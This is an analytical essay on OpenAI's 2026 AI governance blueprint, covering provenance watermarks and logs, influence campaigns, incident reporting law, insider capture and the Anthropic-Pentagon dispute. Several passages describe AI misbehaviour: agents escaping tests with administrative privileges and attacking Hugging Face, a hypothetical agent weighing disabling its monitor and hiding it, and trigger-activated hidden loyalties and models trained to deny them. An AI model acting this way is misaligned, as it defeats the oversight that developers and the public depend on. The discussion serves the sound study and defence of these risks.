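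A modest agreement may still be worth making before a crisis. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that governments should prepare agreements in advance because crises tend to activate existing arrangements and seldom produce new ones. The response to the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 fits this pattern. Countries had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents by September, and they could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for almost thirty years. The Paris Call's promise of shared alerts could be the starting point for a similar convention on AI, but a convention without the United States and China would miss many of the incidents it was meant to cover.

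## Tracing AI content and reporting incidents

Warnings shared between governments are useful only if someone knows what happened and is willing to report it. The April blueprint's "AI trust stack" would help establish what happened, and its incident reporting system would have companies report it to an authority.

### Signatures, watermarks and logs

OpenAI wants to verify the origin of AI-generated content and actions without enabling blanket surveillance, according to The Decoder. Much of the technology already exists for images. A generator can attach a note to each picture recording which tool made it, along with a cryptographic signature computed from both the note and the picture. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if either has changed. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, the company has attached such notes to its images since 2024. The notes follow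 an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose steering committee includes OpenAI.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key vouched for the file and that nobody has altered it since. The picture can still mislead, since a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene. The most common failure is losing the signed note. A screenshot doesn't copy the note, and many websites remove it when a user uploads the file. Most pictures never had a note, so a missing one proves nothing. Forgery is rarer, but in 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture the camera had not taken.

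A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. According to the blog CalcSnippets, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images and previewing a public tool for checking them. SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels in a pattern that a detector can find but people don't notice. The pattern is designed to survive cropping and compression, but redrawing the picture with another generator can destroy this kind of mark. Adding a watermark to a real photograph may do more damage than removing one from a generated image. Someone embarrassed by a real photograph could ask a participating generator for a trivial edit, then point to the watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

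Text offers fewer places to hide a pattern. In one simple method, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model chooses from one half slightly more often. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 words from the favored half, with a standard deviation of 7. If a text contains 140, chance is very unlikely to explain it. But if somebody rewrites half of that text, the 100 original words still include about 70 favored ones and the 100 new words about 50, for a total of 120. About one unmarked text in 350 would score that high by chance, so a platform that flagged texts at that score would accuse some innocent writers if it checked thousands. OpenAI developed its own text watermark but wrote in 2024 that translating the text, or rewording it with another model, could easily defeat it.

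Signatures and watermarks also work only if the generator adds them, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually switch the marking off. Finding a mark is therefore fairly informative, but finding none leaves open whether a human, an unmarked model or a careful forger made the content. OpenAI supports a European code on the transparency of AI-generated content, and its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* describes the company's own approach as two systems that reinforce each other. That is sensible, because a watermark can survive when the signed note does not, and the note carries more detail.

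Tracing an AI agent's actions requires a different method, since an agent that moves money or edits code may leave nothing to label. A log can record which model acted, on whose authority and with which tools. To expose tampering, each entry can include a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone edits entry 40, the fingerprint in entry 41 no longer matches. An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute every later fingerprint, so the operator must regularly give the latest one to an outsider. The agents that escaped OpenAI's tests in July had gained administrative privileges, which might let a system rewrite any records kept on the same machines.

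Even an intact log contains only what the software recorded, so it will be missing any action that bypassed the software. If a thief uses an employee's password, the log will list the thief's actions under the employee's account.

Privacy limits what outsiders can learn from logs. A central record of everything people ask AI systems to do would be close to the surveillance that OpenAI wants to avoid. A better design would leave the full log with the customer and give outsiders only the fingerprints. In a dispute, the customer or a court could produce the relevant entries, and the outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed them. OpenAI is developing something similar for safety checks, called Private Safety Processing. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares the content. This protects a hospital's patient records,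 for example, but works much less well when the customer is misusing the model.

### The influence campaigns of October 2026

OpenAI announced on 8 October that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The campaigns are a good test of the trust stack because both involved deception about where material came from.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, but they mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. Yet much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who,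 as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for Russians.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Roughly a dozen outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write to editors. They also used it to produce batches of social media comments, which few people seem to have noticed. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that efforts to place stories in established media appeared to reach more people than efforts that relied on fake social media accounts.

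Provenance tools would have done little against the most successful parts of these campaigns. Text copied from ChatGPT into a word processor carries no signed note. A forger can print a fake document and photograph it, and the camera may give the photo a valid signature. A government could sign its genuine documents, but an unsigned leak would not look suspicious, because real leakers have good reasons to remove anything that identifies the source. If an actor reads an AI-written script aloud, the recording is of a real human voice.

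The invented journalists are an even harder case because the lie was about their identities. Many real journalists use AI to improve their prose, so an editor could not have used a label for AI-edited articles to work out which contributors existed. Checking references and past employers would have been more useful. People wrote the Social Research Center's best material, so it would have passed any test for AI, but it concealed who controlled the center.

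Watermarks might have helped identify the mass comments, but these were the least effective part. Short comments are also hard to test. A watermark of the strength described above would produce about 14 preferred words in a 20-word comment, but about one in 17 unmarked comments would reach that number by chance. Pooling hundreds of comments from the same account would give a platform a much clearer result, provided the operators had not used a different model for some of them.

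The operators had ChatGPT write reports on their work, apparently for their superiors, including boasts about which outlets had picked up their stories. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* has a section on this internal reporting for each campaign. Records held by the company that runs the model revealed more about these operations than labels or other marks on the published material would have. Such records are also the part of a trust stack that conflicts most with privacy. OpenAI would have learned much less if it had seen only that an account had triggered a moderately severe alert.

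Company records cover only what happens on the company's own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that operators increasingly appeared to use several models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. If an operator did the whole job with an open-weight model on private computers, OpenAI would have no record of it. AI may not have been essential to the October campaigns. OpenAI wrote that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

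*The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, an essay by a university librarian, objects that the trust stack is a technical design that doesn't specify who settles disputes over where content came from. The campaigns support this objection. When a ministry denies that a leaked document is real, a detector's result is at most one piece of evidence, which an editor or a court still has to weigh against the rest.

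The tools look more promising where everyone involved wants them to work and no hostile government has to cooperate. *"People First" Policy Ideas that Complement Each Other* describes recording the origin of AI-generated code as immediately useful. A software project that receives a hundred contributions a day could use accurate labels to decide which ones to check first. A company whose AI agent deleted a customer's files could use a log to find out why.

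### Learning before punishment

A log can show what happened inside a company, but outsiders still depend on the company to tell them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's proposed reporting system is meant for learning and prevention rather than punishment. It also covers cases in which nobody was harmed but a model showed "concerning internal reasoning, unexpected capabilities, or other warning signals."

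American aviation has worked this way for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn the other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and passed it to NASA the following year, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

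A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for details before they remove the pilot's name and add the report to a public database. If several reports describe the same confusing runway sign, NASA can alert the airport. If the mistake broke a rule and the FAA learns of it some other way, the FAA will generally waive the penalty as long as the pilot reported it within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents separately to the federal body that investigates them.

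The scheme works partly because pilots gain protection and lose almost nothing by reporting. An AI company would have more to lose. Reporting that its new model can do something unexpected might show competitors what is possible. Customers might cancel contracts, and anyone suing the company would want to read the report. Pilots also have a personal interest in learning about other people's mistakes, because they are on board when something goes wrong. Executives at an AI company mostly lack that interest.

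NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year, so removing the name from a report usually hides who wrote it. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a report that a very large model had misbehaved during a certain kind of training might identify the company even if the company isn't named. Individuals file the aviation reports, whereas OpenAI proposes that companies share the information. An engineer whose managers would rather not report an incident would need another route. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub for AI, probably at NIST, and asked where such a whistleblower could go.

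But AI companies can also benefit from each other's reports. Anthropic and Meta found their own models' break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed its agents' messages in May and privately reported them, the others might have looked earlier.

Promising not to punish those who report incidents is also riskier with companies than with pilots, because a reckless company could file a report to protect itself. The FAA's exclusions would be a good starting point. Under similar rules, a developer might avoid a fine for an honest configuration mistake that it promptly reported, but not for ignoring its own safety rules to meet a launch date.

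### A near miss, step by step

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an invented American developer, Larkfield, is testing a coding agent on its own network. A monitor flags a passage in which the agent notes that the monitor is slowing it down, and considers switching the monitor off and hiding this from the engineers. The agent then finds a faster way to do the task and leaves the monitor on.

OpenAI describes internal procedures that would fit such a case. An automated system or an employee raises the alarm, and staff judge whether there has been an incident and how severe it is. A response team then looks for the root cause and decides whether the company must report the incident or should voluntarily contact anyone outside. At Larkfield this takes until Wednesday. Staff rule out a fault in the monitor, search two million earlier runs and find eleven similar passages.

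Larkfield, as the developer, would file the report. OpenAI's and The Decoder's summaries of the proposal give no deadline, so the one here is also invented. Nobody is in immediate danger, so a short notice within a week and a full account within a month seem reasonable. The report should include the relevant reasoning, the conditions that produced it, the rate of eleven in two million, and any fix Larkfield has tried. It can leave out the model's weights, customers' data and most of the training method.

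The authority would get all of this and could ask questions. It would then send other developers a shorter version without Larkfield's name. They would learn that an agent had considered disabling a monitor that slowed its work, and what to search for in their own records. If two other companies found the same pattern, the authority would know the problem was not limited to Larkfield. The public might get a yearly count of such cases, with a description of the main types.

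CAISI could be the authority that receives incident reports because, like NASA, it cannot fine anyone. But if CAISI also assessed models before release, as OpenAI proposed in June, companies might worry that a candid report would make the next assessment harder. A separate reporting office inside CAISI would partly solve this.

### What companies already have to report

None of the main rules on frontier models would clearly require Larkfield to report this near miss. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two of the three state laws on frontier models, use the term "critical safety incident". The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code adds deadlines. The table also includes a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks, the Cyber Incident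 Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
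| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights; deaths; other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
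| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incidents at critical infrastructure organisations; ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA |

California's definition of deception covers a model's actions, and the deception in Larkfield's case appeared only in the agent's reasoning. Suppose instead that the agent had switched off the monitor and sent the engineers false status messages, and that Larkfield had confirmed this on the same Monday. Larkfield might then have to file three reports, under different definitions and deadlines. If the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, Larkfield would have until Thursday 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California. The European code would require a report by 6 March, but only if the episode counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

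The state definitions are surprisingly narrow in places. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights falls under the first category only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model that could be used to attack power stations, the developer might have no duty under that category until somebody got hurt. The European code treats the theft itself as reportable, which makes much more sense because the best time to prepare is before the thief uses the model. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

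Near misses get little attention in any of these rules. The European code covers them mainly as background to serious incident reports, which should include any related pattern of near misses. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and provides for a yearly anonymised summary, so it has some of the confidentiality that makes aviation's scheme work. But it has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver, so a company that reports a failure in California may be giving the state evidence that it broke its own safety framework, for which the state can fine it.

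### Defining a reportable incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition covers both harmful events and near misses, but it warns that this may not be usable as it stands. Every answer a model gives to a forbidden question could count as a near miss, because harm could have followed. If a monitor flags one run in 10,000, a company with 50 million runs a day would produce 5,000 flags daily, more than any agency could read.

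Congress faced an easier version of this problem when it wrote the 2022 cyber law. Security specialists had been classifying attacks for decades, and Congress excluded near misses, meaning events that threaten a system without compromising it. It still left CISA to decide who had to report and which incidents were substantial. CISA's draft rule, published in 2024, ran to 447 pages and would have covered an estimated 316,000 organisations. Many companies complained that it was too broad. The final rule was due in October 2025, but the government moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

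A rule for frontier AI would cover far fewer companies than CIRCIA, which should make it quicker to write. But it would have to define near misses, which CIRCIA avoided doing, and possibly worrying model reasoning. CIRCIA does have one provision that suits OpenAI's purposes, which generally bars regulators from using information against a company if they got it only from the company's own report.

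A common compromise is to require reports of serious harm and invite reports of the rest. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to make reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and CBRN threats, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. Aviation has a similar system, but voluntary reporting suits pilots better than it suits a few rival companies. A stricter rule would require a report whenever a model gets around a security control, even if no one is harmed. Such events are observable, and companies should not see thousands of them a day. Reports of worrying reasoning could stay voluntary, with a prompt report for each new type and a monthly count of repeats.

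A good reason not to penalise companies for alarming passages in their models' reasoning is that developers could train the models to stop writing such passages without changing what the models do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a federal bill, makes the related point that reports of escapes can fall because a model has stopped trying to escape or because it has learned to try only when nobody is watching.

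Reports should therefore include how much monitoring a company does. If one developer reports 40 worrying cases from 10 million monitored runs and another reports 2 from 100,000, the second has five times the rate despite its lower total. An authority that compared only totals would reward the company that monitored less.

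## Abuse of AI by company insiders and governments

Incident reports and internal monitoring work only if the company wants to find problems, so they offer little protection when the people who control a model are the danger. The April blueprint addresses this risk with three ideas: public-interest governance for AI companies, limits on what governments may do with AI, and ways for the public to influence how models behave.

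### Companies with a public purpose

According to The Decoder, OpenAI wants frontier developers to "embed public-interest accountability into decision-making", for example by organising as public benefit corporations. It also wants them to commit to sharing the benefits of AI widely, including through large, long-term charitable giving.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, requires directors of such a company to balance shareholders' returns against that purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The law protects directors who give up some profit for the public's sake but doesn't require them to give up much. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a member of the public harmed by the company's model cannot. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication,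 warns that companies "can treat the public as a mere pretext" and that the form has no strong mechanism to stop them.

A company can also drop its benefit corporation status. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly gave up that status in May 2024, but was still describing itself as a benefit corporation in court a year later.

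OpenAI has gone further than the basic public benefit corporation. When it recapitalised in October 2025, its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The most important requires directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain, which had criticised the original plan, called the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

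By the blueprint's criteria, this structure does well on legal form and charitable giving. The foundation has promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health and AI resilience. The structure is weak on accountability. An April 2026 New Yorker article quoted by Mowshowitz reported that the foundation owned 26% of the company and that all but one of the foundation's board members also sat on the company's board. Most of the people who would decide whether to remove the company's directors are therefore directors themselves. The mission-first rule also covers only safety and security, and it is unclear whether it would apply to a contract to supply a government with surveillance tools.

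OpenAI's earlier structure failed in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its undisputed legal power to dismiss Altman, then reinstated him within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Mowshowitz responded to the governance proposal by asking, "How's it working out for you?" Weiss (2026) argues in a law journal that outsiders appointed to protect a start-up's mission often lack the leverage or expertise to counterbalance its founders and investors, and the 2023 episode fits that argument well.

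OpenAI made its 2025 concessions because two state officials had legal authority over its charity. This suggests that a duty someone outside the company can enforce matters more than whether the company is a public benefit corporation.

### Hidden loyalties

OpenAI also wants technical protection against "corporate or insider capture". Developers would secure their models' weights and training systems, monitor high-risk uses, and audit models for manipulative behaviour and "hidden loyalties".

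A model has a hidden loyalty if it secretly serves someone's interests while appearing to serve its users. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* compares such a model to a human spy. For example, an executive could alter a coding model's training so that any software it writes for a government ministry has a weakness only the executive knows how to exploit. The model would do everything else well, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. Every copy would have the same loyalty, which could give one person access to thousands of systems. Forethought also warns that a head of state could push for military AI that puts the leader's commands above the law.

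An auditor can test a model for a hidden loyalty by changing only who benefits. For example, the auditor could have the model judge 1,000 commercial disputes involving company A, then judge the same disputes with company B's name in place of A's. If the model rules for A in 56% of cases and for B in 50%, the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But a loyalty might stay inactive until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, an auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of hitting it. Auditors also need the training data, a record of who changed it, and access to the model's internal activity, which might show that the model is tracking a person who isn't mentioned in the task.

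Experiments with planted secrets suggest that access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors a lot. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with that access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. AuditBench, a 2026 test for auditing methods, contains 56 models with planted behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries. An automated investigator's success varied greatly with how researchers had planted the behaviour, and it generally did worse on models trained more thoroughly to deny the behaviour.

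So auditors can find some hidden loyalties but can't yet guarantee they will find them all. These experiments were also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the investigators were looking for something that somebody had deliberately planted. In a real audit, they would not know whether there was anything to find, and the culprit might control the evidence.

Securing the training systems is an important safeguard against insiders who want to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. If two people must approve every change to the training data, and neither can edit the record of approvals, an executive would need an accomplice to do this. The same precautions help stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights.

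The insiders that monitoring has to stop include the chief executive, so some alerts would have to go to an independent board member or an outside auditor. The monitoring of internal use that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack could, for instance, catch an employee using an unreleased model to spy on directors, but it would do little against senior management if only senior management received the alerts.

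### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments can abuse AI on a larger scale than most companies can, and they can punish a company that refuses to help. In a passage Crews quotes, OpenAI asks for "clear rules for how governments can and cannot use AI". Such rules would have to settle a lot, as a dispute that began before the blueprint shows.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February the company refused. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department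 ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court opinion that gives this chronology. The same court had said in an April order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that Anthropic's refusal prompted the decision.

A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On this view, the government objected to letting "a tech company" share control of military operations. The objection is serious because nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work.

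Anthropic's best argument is that the law permits more than people might expect. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In a court brief, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the department and other agencies collect, and the dangers of applying AI to it. A model could summarise the movements of ten million people, which is more than any team of analysts could read. The shortage of analysts used to limit this practice, but AI could turn it into mass surveillance without any change in the law, so "any lawful use" would permit it.

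Courts have disagreed about the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which rests on a different law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

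The majority accepted the fear that the model might have a hidden loyalty to its developer. This is an unusual case of secrecy, because Anthropic's restrictions were written in its contract, where the department could read them. But the department could not easily verify that the model contained no other restrictions, and reliable audits for hidden loyalties would have helped both sides.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

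### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* explains that some observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker than the ones Hegseth had just rejected. OpenAI said they were stronger. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

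The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. If the department relaxed its policy, the restriction might weaken too. OpenAI says this can't happen because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, but in the published extract only the weapons directive is cited with the date of a particular version.

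The surveillance clause originally ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the parties added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data, which directly addresses the problem of data brokers. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. The new text still covers only intentional surveillance. If an agency analysed every phone near a foreign embassy to find spies, it would also surveil thousands of Americans, but its lawyers might say this was unintentional.

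Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on running the models in the cloud, controlling the safeguards and having security-cleared staff involved. Cloud hosting makes the models hard to use in a drone that has to fly without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for weapons elsewhere. OpenAI's control over the safeguards is also the kind of power that worried the court in Anthropic's case. If a classifier blocked something the department considered authorised, OpenAI could face the same accusation. The Intercept (2026) objected that neither side had released the full contract, so outsiders could not check OpenAI's assurances.

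In July OpenAI published more general principles, which also apply to its existing Pentagon work, according to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). Unlike the contract extract, the principles define human judgement over the use of force. People must decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, where, for how long and under what constraints, but they need not approve each action. A commander could apparently tell drones to attack any armoured vehicle within a ten-kilometre zone for two hours, subject to OpenAI's "heightened scrutiny". Many people would call that an autonomous weapon, so a law that banned autonomous weapons without defining them would leave the main disagreement unresolved.

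OpenAI says its decisions on particular cases will build up precedent, as in common law. But it promises to share the precedents only within the company, where security rules allow. Citizens could not read them and argue from them, as they can with the decisions of a common-law court.

### Reliability and records

A lawful use can still do a lot of harm if the system is often wrong, which is presumably why OpenAI wants "especially high standards" of reliability for governments. Suppose an agency screens ten million people, 100 of whom are plotters, with a system that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of the people flagged would be innocent. A useful standard would therefore limit the number of wrong accusations in actual use, as well as requiring good accuracy on a test.

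OpenAI also argues that AI could make it easier to hold officials accountable. AI-assisted work leaves detailed digital records, which oversight bodies could examine with their own AI tools. The company wants to update the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, so that citizens and watchdog groups can use AI to investigate specific questions. The government would also have to decide when AI logs count as federal records that agencies must keep.

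A narrow definition of a record could let an agency delete evidence of abuse. For example, an official might ask a model to find grounds for refusing 400 visa applications. The agency would keep the refusal letters, which might all look reasonable, but it could delete the instruction to the model, which would show that the official had chosen the outcome first.

In August OpenAI announced $5 million in training, technical support and credits for government oversight bodies. According to its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), it will also test tools that show reviewers a model's inputs, outputs and tool use. This is a good idea, but the scale is small. An earlier pilot contract between OpenAI and the Defense Department had a ceiling of $200 million, forty times as much. Having inspectors use OpenAI's tools to examine the use of its models also creates a conflict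 of interest, though the company says the inspectors will control the evidence and the tools will work with other models where feasible.

Only authorised officials would see the findings. In the most sensitive cases, the public could not get them through freedom of information requests, since the law exempts classified material. Oversight would depend on whether inspectors are free to report what they find. Better software would not have stopped President Trump from dismissing about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

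### More government power, and no penalty

Crews welcomes the limits on government but says the plan as a whole "ultimately expands the federal AI footprint". Federal agencies already buy AI, fund it and in some cases shield its developers from liability, so he thinks no private framework can counterbalance their influence.

The Anthropic dispute is good evidence for his argument. The Pentagon used a 2018 procurement security law against an American company that had refused a contract term. An assessment body such as CAISI could come under similar pressure to punish a developer that had annoyed the White House.

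Crews' objection applies to some government powers over AI more than others. An official who tests whether models can help make biological weapons does not gain the ability to track protesters. An inspector with good AI tools adds to the government's use of AI but also restrains other parts of the government. If agencies gave up AI, company insiders would still have it, and fewer people in government would understand what those insiders were doing. The objection is strongest against powers that officials can turn on a particular company. Congress could define the permitted purposes of those powers narrowly and guarantee quick court review.

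Mowshowitz agrees that the limits are necessary but asks, "Or else what?" He notes that OpenAI seems content to supply the models anyway. OpenAI says it can terminate its Pentagon contract if the department breaks the terms, and its July principles allow it to narrow, suspend or end any partnership. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can hold to a limit even when it loses a lot by doing so. But the Pentagon had another supplier within hours, so one company's threat to leave is weak unless its competitors insist on the same limits.

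A law could do better, because Congress could refuse to fund prohibited uses, keep the resulting evidence out of court and let victims sue. OpenAI said in July that it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It had already objected to governments using AI "to amass power and control their citizens" in its March 2025 response to a White House consultation. Yet the policy priorities that OpenAI (2026) published in June, which it described as not exhaustive, did not include limits on government use.

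Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* is among the critiques that contrast the blueprint's language with the company's lobbying. OpenAI researcher Ecoffet answered sceptics in April by accepting that "at this stage these are just words" and that much more would have to follow. On government use, the obvious next step would be for OpenAI to back a specific bill with penalties.

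### Asking the public

OpenAI does not want alignment to be "defined only by engineers or executives behind closed doors". It proposes that developers publish model specifications, which describe how their systems should behave, and that governments create representative ways for the public to contribute.

A specification might cover, for example, whose instructions a model should follow when a user and the business deploying it disagree. OpenAI has published one since May 2024. A published specification helps outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or a policy. If a model refuses to criticise one politician but readily criticises another, and the specification requires equal treatment, the difference is a fault. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties could also compare the model's behaviour with the specification. But publishing a specification does not prove that the model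 follows it.

Developers have also asked the public how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a model, then trained an experimental version on the results. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and compared their views with its specification. Respondents mostly agreed with it, and the company made some changes where they didn't.

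Public input has therefore led to only a few small changes. In both exercises, the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, and it did not ask whether it should sell its models to the military.

Mowshowitz dismisses the whole idea. He thinks people already have plenty of ways to give input, that their input gets ignored, and that on many of these topics they have nothing wise to contribute. He has a point about technical matters, such as how sensitive a biology classifier should be. But whether the police may use AI to identify people at a demonstration is mostly a question of values, and ordinary people are as entitled to answer it as engineers are.

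The harder problem is that an assembly's recommendations can be ignored, but Ireland found a partial remedy. In 2016 its parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens, which recommended changing the country's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee had to consider the recommendation, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The assembly mattered because politicians had agreed beforehand to respond to it. An AI developer could similarly promise to adopt an assembly's recommendations within, say, six months or publish its reasons for rejecting them.

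## From the April ideas to proposed federal rules

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed federal legislation based on some of its April ideas, but left out public input. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its nine-page paper dated 2 June, lists what Congress should require of companies that build frontier models.

| April idea | What OpenAI proposed in June |
|---|---|
| Audits of frontier models | Compulsory: a CAISI evaluation before release, a yearly outside audit and periodic technical assessments |
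| Incident reporting | Compulsory for critical safety incidents involving deployed models; near misses not mentioned |
| International network | Shared methods and coordinated responses among democracies |
| Safety systems for biology and cybersecurity | Public investment in defences; agencies study newer ideas |
| AI trust stack and containment playbooks | Agencies study feasibility, costs and benefits |
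| Limits on government use of AI | Only a ban on agencies using frontier models that have had no recognised safety evaluation |
| Public-interest governance and public input | Not included |

Two of the nine ideas became proposed legal duties for companies. Both had precedents in state law, which made them easier to propose. Containment playbooks had no such precedent, and in a policy agenda published a day later, OpenAI placed them among the "more ambitious ideas" for the future.

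The limit on incident reporting soon looked like a mistake. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were in testing, so OpenAI might not have had to report the attack under its own proposal. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted companies to promptly notify anyone whose protected systems their models break into during development or evaluation. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but not the messages that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other since May.

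### A test that cannot stop a release

In April OpenAI wanted only to prepare for a future with compulsory audits. In June it asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI has the necessary staff and expertise. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block its release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

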